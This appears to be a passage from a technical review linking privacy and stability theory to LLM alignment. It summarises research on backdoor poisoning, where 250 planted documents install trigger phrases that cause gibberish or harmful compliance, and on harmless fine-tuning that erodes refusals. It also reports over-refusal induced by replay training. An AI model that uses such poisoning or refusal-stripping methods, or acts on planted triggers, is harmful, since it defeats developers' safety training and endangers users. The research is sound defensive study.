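Several recent studies of private alignment use direct preference optimization (DPO). Like RLHF, it uses people's choices between two responses, but it has no separate reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model.

Applying DP-SGD to DPO can reduce accuracy and slow training. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, tried it on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with Anthropic-HH, a dataset of 161,000 dialogues in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. Even at ε = 16, which is very weak privacy, the model ranked the preferred reply higher in only 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% after ordinary DPO. Training also took six times as long. *Vision Paper* (2026) suggests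 a reason for such failures. The DPO gradient is the difference between the gradients for the two responses, so the signal is weak early in training and the noise can overwhelm it.

Jiang and colleagues therefore protect only the label that records which of the two responses the person preferred. Reversing this label changes an example's gradient along a single direction, which depends only on the text. Their method, PrivDPO, adds randomness only in that direction by multiplying each example's loss by a random factor that averages 1. With PrivDPO, the Qwen model ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly at ε = 1 and 59.4% at ε = 0.5, compared with 64.8% for ordinary DPO.

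Label privacy is weaker than the stability the swap proof requires. The proof replaces a whole training example with a fresh one, but label privacy limits only the effect of reversing someone's choice between two responses. A version of the proof still works if two people independently judge the same pair of responses and the model trains on one of their judgments. At ε = 1, the model's average agreement with that judgment can exceed its agreement with the other by at most 46 percentage points. This bound doesn't limit how much agreement can differ between training prompts and new ones.

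The measured gap between training and test pairs was nevertheless small for PrivDPO. Jiang and colleagues compared how much training improved predictions of people's choices on each set. For ordinary DPO, the improvement was 7 to 10 points larger on training pairs. For PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was less than one point on all three datasets. It was also near zero at ε = 1, where the model learned almost as much as with ordinary DPO, so the small gap was not simply a result of learning less.

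*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) protects the prompts and responses as well as the labels. Its method, DPPrefSyn, groups similar preferences and fits a simple private reward model to each group. Another language model then writes several responses to each public prompt, and the method uses the reward models to select the best and worst as a new training pair. A developer can train on these pairs in the ordinary way, and the trained model is still private with respect to the original data by the post-processing lemma.

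The table compares private training with the same method without privacy. The first two rows show the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly. The other rows show the share of prompts for which an AI judge preferred the model's response to the one people had chosen.

| Study and method | What is private | ε | Private | Not private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD, Qwen2.5-3B | Whole example | 16 | 55% | 64% |
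| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO, Qwen2.5-3B | Label | 1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Gao and Yang, DP-SGD, Pythia-2.8B | Whole example | 2 | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| Gao and Yang, DP-SGD, Llama-3-8B | Whole example | 4 | 45.8% | 59.1% |
| Gao and Yang, DPPrefSyn, Llama-3-8B | Whole example | 4 | 60.3% | 61.5% |

The performance drop from DP-SGD ranges from less than 2 points to more than 13. The studies used different models, datasets and measures, so it is hard to say why. DPPrefSyn's good results also depend on which model generates the responses. It scored 60.3% with responses from a Qwen model but 42.3% with responses from a Llama model, which is lower than DP-SGD scored on the real data.

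In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that a private version of the AdamW optimiser improves alignment quality by up to 15% over earlier private methods when ε is between 2 and 5. They measure alignment quality by a reward model's average score on 300 held-out prompts. They describe their privacy accounting in two inconsistent ways, so their values of ε may not be comparable with those in other studies.

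Gao and Yang also tested how well an attacker could tell whether a given example was in the training set. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect detection. The AUC was 73.5% for a Qwen model after ordinary DPO and 70.2% after DP-SGD at ε = 4. A successful attack is a test function with a large gap. An AUC of 70.2% implies that, for some threshold, the share of examples with attack scores above it differs by at least 22 percentage points between training data and fresh data. DP-SGD at ε = 4 therefore left this model far from distributional generalization. For models trained on DPPrefSyn's synthetic pairs, the AUC was about 51%.

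In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study preference labels that are both private and corrupted. People protect their own labels by flipping them at random (27% of them at a privacy level of ε = 1), and an adversary who can inspect the data changes a limited share of the labels. For linear reward models, Zhou and colleagues show that the adversary's changes are harder to deal with if they happen after the random flips than before them. They found the same in experiments on GPT-2 Large.

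An intuitive explanation is that the learner must scale up the labels to undo the effect of the random flips, by a factor of about 2.2 at ε = 1. False labels that the adversary introduces before the flips are randomized along with the honest ones, but the learner scales up those introduced afterwards without any such randomization. Protecting labels at the source therefore does not make training stable against bad labels that enter later.

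The error bound of Zhou and colleagues also depends on coverage. It grows when the responses in the data vary little in the ways that distinguish a better model's responses from a reference model's, even if all the labels are given honestly and made public.

### The missing test of refusals

No published study appears to have measured how often a language model refuses unfamiliar or adversarial prompts after differentially private training. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their models on the test portions of the training datasets. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) does use attacks, but they are designed to extract training data or detect which examples were in it.

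Such a test is more pressing for PrivDPO because Jiang and colleagues first fine-tune the model equally on preferred and rejected responses. Developers usually fine-tune only on the preferred responses before DPO, but that would reveal the private preference labels. In a dataset about harmlessness, some rejected responses are harmful, so the model first learns to imitate them and the private stage has to undo this.

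*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) offers a template for the missing experiment. The study started with Llama models whose refusals had already been removed, so any later refusals would come mainly from the new training. It used DPO to train some models on 2,889 English examples and others on 34,668 examples in twelve languages. Other training sets left out English or included only six widely used languages.

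A test of stability could use the same starting models, with a few changes:

- **Training data.** One set would be entirely in English and another would cover twelve languages, with the same total number of examples. Otherwise, the effect of coverage would be mixed up with the effect of having more data, which also makes private training easier.
- **Training methods.** Each set would go through ordinary training, clipping alone, noise alone, and DP-SGD at several values of ε. Tao, in *Is Privacy Noise Helpful Regularization or Harmful Optimization Noise*, a student course report, makes this comparison for small language models. Mild noise helped a little when there was very little data, but stronger noise mostly did harm.
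- **Matched controls.** Private models may refuse less everywhere because they have learned less. The researchers would therefore stop some ordinary runs early, at the point where they refuse as many fresh English prompts as the private models do.
- **Repeated runs.** Each method would need several random seeds and several independently drawn training sets.
- **Measurements.** The researchers would count refusals on training prompts, fresh English prompts and prompts in the other languages. They would also run a fixed automated jailbreak and an adaptive attack with a limited number of attempts. Harmless prompts would show whether a model simply refuses everything.

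The theorems predict that the more stable methods will have smaller gaps between training prompts and new English prompts, including for the fixed jailbreak. They do not predict the average refusal rate in other languages for models trained only in English, but they suggest that sufficiently stable models trained on separate English samples should behave alike in those languages. If private models also refused more often than the matched controls in those languages, that would be evidence that clipping or noise changes which rule a model learns, which no stability theorem covers.

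The main practical difficulty is getting enough data. In one of the experiments above, a model trained with DP-SGD learned little from 161,000 preference pairs, so a few thousand examples may not be enough. Refusals may be easier to learn, though, because they are more consistent than people's preferences between two conversational replies.

### Staying close to a reference model

Other methods try to preserve aligned behaviour during later fine-tuning by limiting how the model changes. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested several of these methods against emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026, first appeared August 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice,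 using 5,400 examples each time. An AI judge scored the models' answers to eight general questions, each in three formats.

They compared five kinds of intervention:

- **KL penalty.** Training penalises changes in the model's predicted probabilities, relative to the original model, on the fine-tuning data.
- **Feature penalty (LDIFS).** This is similar but penalises changes in the model's internal activations.
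- **Persona vector.** The developer finds a direction in the activations that separates "evil" responses from helpful ones, then adds it during training. The weights then have less need to shift in that direction themselves.
- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil assistant.
- **Interleaving.** The developer mixes in ordinary helpful examples, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. In the best version, Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, and filtered out refusals because these led to more incoherent answers.

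The table averages the 7-billion-parameter model's results over the four datasets.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
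| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues use the last column to check that the model can still learn what a customer is teaching it, so higher scores are better, even though the column may look like a measure of failure. By this standard, the KL penalty and the persona vector block some of the intended learning, and interleaving does not. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

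The KL penalty and the persona vector also impaired learning on some harmless tasks. In one task, the model had to simplify algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, but with the KL penalty the model never got above 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, so it is unclear how much it would impair learning on realistic tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems normally raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the persona vector accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength.

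The KL penalty limits how far the trained model A(S) moves from the model the developer started with, while algorithmic stability limits how much A(S) differs from A(S′), the model trained after replacing one example in S. If all 5,400 examples contain bad medical advice, replacing one hardly changes what the model learns overall. A stable algorithm can therefore move the model far from its starting point and produce nearly the same misaligned model from either set.

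A model can also stay close to its starting point without being stable. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model fail on one of 10,000 prompts without changing its other responses, and the first training example determines which prompt it fails on. The trained model is always very close to the original on average, but replacing the first example moves the failure to a different prompt.

The two properties are still related. If fine-tuning on any dataset changed the expected loss on every prompt by at most 0.01, the expected losses of any two fine-tuned models would differ by at most 0.02 on each prompt, so β would be at most 0.02. A penalty does not guarantee this, because a large change to the model can still lower the total training loss if it improves the fit enough. Kaczér and colleagues also compute the penalty only on the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't directly limit changes on other prompts.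 Theorems that do link a penalty to stability, as in Horwitz and colleagues' analysis of preference games, need further assumptions about the training problem.

Interleaving instead works by adding general conversation to a training set that would otherwise contain only one narrow subject, so the data cover more of the prompts on which the model might go wrong. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples using models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice, and those examples also helped when a model was trained on insecure code. This is evidence that coverage helps, and interleaving does not change how stable the training algorithm is.

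### What stability costs rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) argues that stability limits how much a model can learn from one example, which is a problem if that example is the only one of its kind. Feldman calls an example memorised if the model gets it right much more often when that example is in the training set than when it is not. Many real datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of input, and a learner that does not memorise will do worse on them.

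For example, suppose 10% of prompts from P belong to 1,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of one in 10,000. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, about 370 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and those kinds together make up about 3.7% of fresh prompts. Suppose the right response to each kind is equally likely to be a refusal or an answer, and no other example helps predict which. A learner that copies the response from the single example gets all fresh prompts of those 370 kinds right.

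A TV-stable algorithm with ρ = 0.05 can't do this. Changing the one example from a refusal to an answer can change the probability that the model refuses by at most 0.05. At best, the model refuses 52.5% of the time when it should refuse and 47.5% of the time when it should answer, so it gets at least 47.5% of these prompts wrong. This adds about 1.8 percentage points to its overall error rate. Its generalization gap can still be small, because it does almost as badly on the training examples.

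The argument is weaker for a pretrained language model, which may have learned enough about a rare subject to respond correctly without an example. It is strongest for rules that could not be predicted from the pretraining data, such as a developer's decision to allow questions about one restricted chemical but not another. A developer can also avoid the problem by writing more examples. With 20 examples of a kind and ρ = 0.05, the limit disappears because replacing all 20 could change the probability of refusal from 0 to 1.

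DP-SGD can also disproportionately reduce accuracy for groups larger than this. Kulynych and colleagues report that Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that DP-SGD reduced accuracy on CelebA more for faces with darker skin than for faces with lighter skin. Examples from a poorly learned group tend to have large gradients, so clipping removes more of their signal. If the group is also small, it has fewer examples to average out the noise.

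Importance sampling can offset this, but at the same noise level it weakens the privacy guarantee. Suppose a developer trains on batches of about 50 prompts from a set of 10,000, of which 50 are in Zulu. With uniform sampling, each prompt has a one in 200 chance of entering a batch. To make half of each batch Zulu on average, each Zulu prompt needs a one in two chance. Kulynych and colleagues show that the privacy guarantee depends on the highest sampling probability, which is now 100 times larger. When ε is small, it grows roughly in proportion to that probability, so the developer must add much more noise or accept a much weaker guarantee. The same problem probably explains the poor result on the plant and animal photographs, which included a very small group. Importance sampling reached only 51.4% accuracy on the worst group with private training, compared with 70.6% without it.

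## Experiments that change a few training examples

Stability theorems put upper limits on how much a model can change when one training example changes. Lower limits come from data poisoning experiments, in which researchers plant a few documents in a training set and measure how differently the resulting model behaves.

### Planted documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training data, intending to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. Thirty-six of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The other 36 were of the two smaller sizes and trained on half or twice that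 amount. The researchers trained each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of added documents with three random seeds.

The researchers tested the models on 300 held-out prompts and measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

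The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of planted examples largely determined how often the model complied after the trigger, and whether the rest of the data contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests that had no trigger or only a similar-looking phrase. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

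These behaviours are not necessarily permanent. In another experiment, a planted habit of switching from English to German slowly faded as the model trained on clean data. The researchers did not test whether behaviours planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training.

### A lower limit on β

Let K be the set of models whose perplexity rises by more than 50 after the trigger. The probability that training returns a model in K is about 0 on clean data and about 1 when 250 documents are planted. If planted documents replace clean ones one at a time, at least one replacement must raise this probability by about 1/250, or 0.004, or more. Therefore ρ is at least about 0.004, and so is β if the loss is a score for producing gibberish after the trigger. If the first 100 planted documents have almost no effect, the other 150 account for nearly all of the increase, and the lower bound rises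 to about 0.007.

As long as 250 planted documents remain enough while the dataset grows, β can't fall below 0.004, so it doesn't meet Bousquet and Elisseeff's requirement that it shrink in proportion to 1/n. If the documents in the largest training set are as long on average as the planted ones, n is about 155 million, and 0.004 is about 600,000 times 1/n.

In the pretraining experiments, larger models were mostly trained on larger datasets, so the training algorithm also changed with n. The fine-tuning experiments are better controlled because they used the same model while the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold.

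Hardt and colleagues' bound for convex losses may explain why more clean data doesn't help. The bound is proportional to the sum of the step sizes divided by n, the number of training examples. With a constant step size and a fixed number of passes through the data, that sum grows in proportion to n, so the bound stays the same. Each example still moves the weights by about one step, however many other examples there are. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their models with one pass at a constant step size. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so this is only a plausible explanation.

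A model with planted behaviour can do very well on ordinary tests. If the trigger appears in one in 10 million prompts from P, complete failure on those prompts adds at most 0.00001 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a one in 10,000 chance of including the trigger. Uniform stability takes the worst case over all inputs, including triggers, while error stability compares average losses, which may hardly differ.

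Even the formal guarantee for fresh data from P could hold, since a β of 0.004 would limit the expected gap to 0.4 percentage points. The guarantee for unfamiliar inputs would fail because it depends on β√n. With β = 0.004 and 155 million documents, the limit on how much the failure rate on Q varies between training sets is about 68, and any limit above 1 is useless. Two developers with separate samples from P could therefore get models that behave very differently on some rare kind of prompt, and neither would notice from tests on P.

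### How many examples a private algorithm needs

Differential privacy limits what a small group of examples can do. If replacing one example multiplies any probability by at most e^ε, replacing k examples multiplies it by at most e^(kε). Moving a behaviour from 1% to 99% multiplies its probability by 99, so for δ = 0

k ≥ ln(99)/ε ≈ 4.6/ε

Raising the probability of the behaviour from 1% to 99% requires changing at least 5 examples at ε = 1 and 46 at ε = 0.1, based only on how fast privacy allows that probability to rise. Privacy also limits how fast the probability of *not* showing the behaviour can fall. Applying both limits one example at a time raises the minimum to 8 examples at ε = 1 and 79 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8, a single example could be enough.

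Even ε = 0.1, which counts as strong privacy, would therefore not rule out an attack with 250 documents. To guarantee that 250 replacements can't raise the rate of a behaviour from 1% to more than 2%, a developer would need an ε of about 0.003. Private training may resist planted documents better than it guarantees, just as Kulynych and colleagues measured much smaller gaps than their theorem allows.

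The limit applies equally to harmful examples and to the safety examples that teach a model to refuse. Suppose a private algorithm with ε = 0.1 has learned from 10,000 examples to refuse 99% of harmful requests. Replacing ten of those examples with harmful ones can raise compliance from 1% to at most 2.7%. If the same algorithm has learned to comply 99% of the time, replacing ten examples with refusals can raise the refusal rate from 1% to at most 2.7%. A developer who wants to add a new refusal therefore has to supply enough examples of it, so stability makes refusals for rare cases harder to teach.

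### Harmless data that weaken refusals

Customers often fine-tune a model after its developer has finished safety training. The stability of this second run limits how much the final model depends on each of the customer's examples. Stability in the developer's training does not limit the damage from the second run.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on samples from Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets of ordinary instructions. They used both the models as released and versions with extra training on 256 or 10,000 safety examples. They also compared LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with updating every weight. The table shows how often the Llama models complied with harmful requests after training on Alpaca, averaged over two seeds.

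| Extra safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Training on 100 examples while updating all the weights also lowered the released Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, accuracy was 68% and the model kept refusing. Some of the collapse may therefore come from large weight updates more than from the content of the examples.

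A common explanation is that a few harmless examples have gradients like those of harmful data, and so push the model towards compliance. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. The version with 256 safety examples then complied with 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% after training on 100 random examples. Choosing examples this way reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

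Repairing the model also took few examples. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A differentially private algorithm would have made this repair harder, because with ε = 0.1, ten examples could raise a refusal rate of 14% to at most 39%.

Differential privacy would also be a poor way to prevent the damage. With 100 examples and ε = 0.01, a customer's whole dataset could multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most 2.7. This limit would keep the model's refusals fairly safe, but it would also stop the customer from teaching the model much that is new.

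Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied a more specific way that harmless data can make a model less safe. An aligned model sometimes refuses harmless questions because they look dangerous. Training it to answer them may make it less likely to refuse in general, including when a request is harmful.

In these experiments, two conditions had to hold together. The model had to refuse often enough at the start for training to require a large change, and it had to be unable to fit the new answers by learning some superficial feature of the questions. The model initially refused 91% of the questions in one dataset and 94% in another, but only the second dataset had such a feature. The model complied with 69% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset and 5% after training on the second.

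The main experiments tested three models on three sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench. An AI judge scored responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The AdvBench scores after training were as follows.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary instructions | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless questions that models tend to refuse | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
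| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

A content filter flagged none of the examples behind the middle row. The model complied with 11% of harmful requests when these examples made up 10% of a 1,000-example dataset, and with 94% when they made up all of it. Most of the increase came after their share passed 70%. Mixing in up to 2,000 examples of ordinary tasks only partly reduced the harm.

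Wang and colleagues also came close to a direct test of stability. They made four versions of a 100-example dataset, changing only the wording of the questions. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in the four versions, and the harm scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. The experiment used a single seed, but the rise in harm scores fits their explanation.

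Wang and colleagues' results for ordinary instructions look much better than those Guo and colleagues got by training all the weights, probably because Wang and colleagues used LoRA. Wang and colleagues' study mainly concerns sensitivity to data, but it also compares weight updates. The distinctive part of the update from these harmless examples was somewhat more like updates from harmful training than the update from ordinary fine-tuning was.

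### Choosing and replaying safety examples

A developer might make refusals last longer by choosing different examples for the initial safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) did the instruction and safety training of a Llama-2-7B base model themselves so that they could control the data. From a pool of about 7,700 safety examples, they selected those most similar to a later fine-tuning task, those least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity using a model's internal representations.

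The table shows the share of harmful responses after later fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 5,000, plus safety examples during later fine-tuning | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that similar safety data make refusals more fragile, and report differences of up to 10.33 percentage points. The largest is in the last row, where the later fine-tuning also included safety examples. Without those examples, the difference for the sets of 5,000 was at most 5 points on both harmless tasks. After fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, the model with the least similar set of 5,000 did slightly worse than the others. The scores are consistent with about 300 test responses each, so differences of a few points could easily be due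 to chance.

The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. With the full pool, the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%. The experiment changes the developer's own examples, as the definition of stability does. The two sets of 5,000 can differ in at most about 2,800 examples because they come from the same pool. Switching between them moved the result by only 5 points, so the model's behaviour was fairly stable with respect to the choice of safety data, even though it still gave harmful responses about 40% of the time.

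Another remedy is replay, which mixes earlier kinds of examples into later training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used LoRA to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. Without replay, the rate of compliance with harmful requests, averaged over all six task orders, rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the tasks.

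They then added 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000. The replay examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but risky-looking requests with helpful answers. They trained the model either on the written responses or to match the original model's predicted probabilities for those responses, a method called distillation. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral, harmful requests answered | Mistral, harmless requests refused | Llama, harmful requests answered | Llama, harmless requests refused |
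| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Written responses | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Training on the written responses almost eliminated harmful answers but made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 13% to 66%. Distillation mostly preserved the original behaviour, which suits Llama better than Mistral, which was already answering half of the harmful requests. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a customer who checked only those would not notice the extra refusals.

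Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the direction in the models' activations that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. In Mistral, distillation barely changed this direction. Training on the written responses rotated it considerably but produced far fewer harmful answers, so staying close to the original model's internals was not a good guide to safety.

Replay, like the interleaving that Kaczér and colleagues tested, adds training data that covers prompts the new task leaves out. It depends on the model being sensitive to a few hundred examples. The reasoning that gave 0.004 for planted documents also gives a lower limit on β for each of these comparisons.

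| Comparison | Examples that differ | Change in behaviour | β is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted documents (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | About 0 to about 1 | 0.004 |
| Examples least like harmful data, or random ones (Guo and colleagues) | Up to 100 | 54.2% to 83.0% | 0.003 |
| Rewording the same 100 questions (Wang and colleagues) | 100 | 1.07 to 2.03 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.002 |
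| Replay examples ignored or learned, Mistral (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado) | 500 | 71.2% to 1.0% | 0.001 |
| Most or least similar safety data (Hsiung and colleagues) | Up to about 2,800 | 44.7% to 39.7% | 0.00002 |

These figures come from one to three runs per condition. The true β could be much larger, because the calculation spreads the change evenly over all the examples. The replay figure comes from a control in which the 500 examples were present but did not affect the weights. Safety examples and harmful examples have effects of roughly the same size here, as we would expect from the privacy calculation.

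### The curvature account

The experiments above mostly change the training data and observe the behaviour. The data affects behaviour through the weights, so refusals could be fragile because a few examples change the weights a lot or because a small change in the weights is enough to break them. Algorithmic stability depends on both the size of the change and its effect. The proof by Hardt and colleagues, for example, bounds the change in the weights and then multiplies that bound by the sensitivity of the loss to the weights.

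Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, concentrate on sensitivity to weights. For a small change Δθ from the aligned weights θ*, they approximate the loss of alignment by

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on alignment prompts respond to a change in each direction. They assume that F is large in only a few directions. A random update to billions of weights would almost entirely miss those directions, so harmless fine-tuning ought to be safe. Their explanation for why it isn't has four steps.

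1. At first, the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
2. The gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about −tg + ½t²Hg, where H contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and describes its curvature.
3. The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second may not. If Hg has a component of size γ in them, weighted by how sensitive they are, the movement there is about ½γt².
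4. The loss of alignment is half the square of this movement, or about γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable under these conditions, which include the curvature in step 3. Their argument applies only early in training, and only when the model starts out optimal on the alignment prompts. The theorems as stated also leave an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the quartic law needs a further argument that this term is negligible.

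The experiments don't test the quartic law, because they don't track damage over time, but they confirm that F is concentrated in a few directions. Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Five of the datasets appear below.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
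| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Training the Llama model with LoRA on conversation summaries or mathematics did not make it more harmful, so damage is not inevitable in practice. The researchers also computed an overlap score, which multiplies the measured change in weights by F on both sides, as in the formula above. When they trained all the weights, this score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, but it did not do so for LoRA or for a set of harmless instructions chosen to resemble harmful data. The score combines both kinds of sensitivity, since the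 data determine the change in weights and F determines how much that change matters.

Guo and colleagues measured the same matrix at different stages. Safety training made the model about a hundred times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in one part of the final layer rose 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. The final layer also controlled the behaviour, since copying its activations from the aligned model into the damaged one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. The damaged model apparently still contained the information needed to refuse, which would explain why ten examples could repair it.

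They also tried a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes affect it less. With 100 examples, the method reduced compliance from 60% to 42% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples. With 5,000 examples, compliance was 49%. This robustness to weight changes helped, but it did not stop a long series of small updates from adding up.

### The claim that models resist alignment

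A different explanation for why refusals are fragile is that pretraining uses far more data than alignment does. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that datasets pull on a model like springs, each with a stiffness proportional to the dataset's size. When the model is trained further, its fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor of about a million if the pretraining set is a million times larger.

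Ji and colleagues derive this by treating the model as a program that compresses all its training data together. Their theorem assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption they name as its main limitation. The theorem also ignores the order of training, because it treats the datasets as one combined set. The experiments with three tasks showed that order matters a great deal, and the customer's data come last.

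The experiments test two predictions. One is that moving a model back towards its earlier behaviour is easier than moving it forward. Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, covering three models and three datasets, the training loss was lower in the backward direction. Some differences were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the two directions use different texts, and the earlier version's outputs may simply be easier to predict.

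The other prediction is that more deeply aligned models revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started out better but fell faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was also faster in larger models (tested from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). These results concern sensitivity to data, and their direction agrees with the theory. But a 1.5-fold range of pretraining data is too narrow to show that the effect is proportional to dataset size.

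Later experiments do not fit the second prediction well. Models with 10,000 extra safety examples kept more of their refusals than models with 256 in all four combinations of model and harmless dataset that Guo and colleagues tested. Hsiung and colleagues also found that more safety data left fewer harmful responses after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. Both studies used harmless data for these comparisons, while Ji and colleagues trained directly against the earlier behaviour, so the results may not conflict outright. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nevertheless starts from the spring theory and extends it to individual examples.

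The clean data contained no examples of how to respond to the trigger, so nothing in them counteracted the planted documents. This explains how 250 documents could have an effect in a dataset of 260 billion tokens, which also seems at first to contradict the theory. Refusals are different because pretraining data include many texts that answer questions a safe model should refuse.

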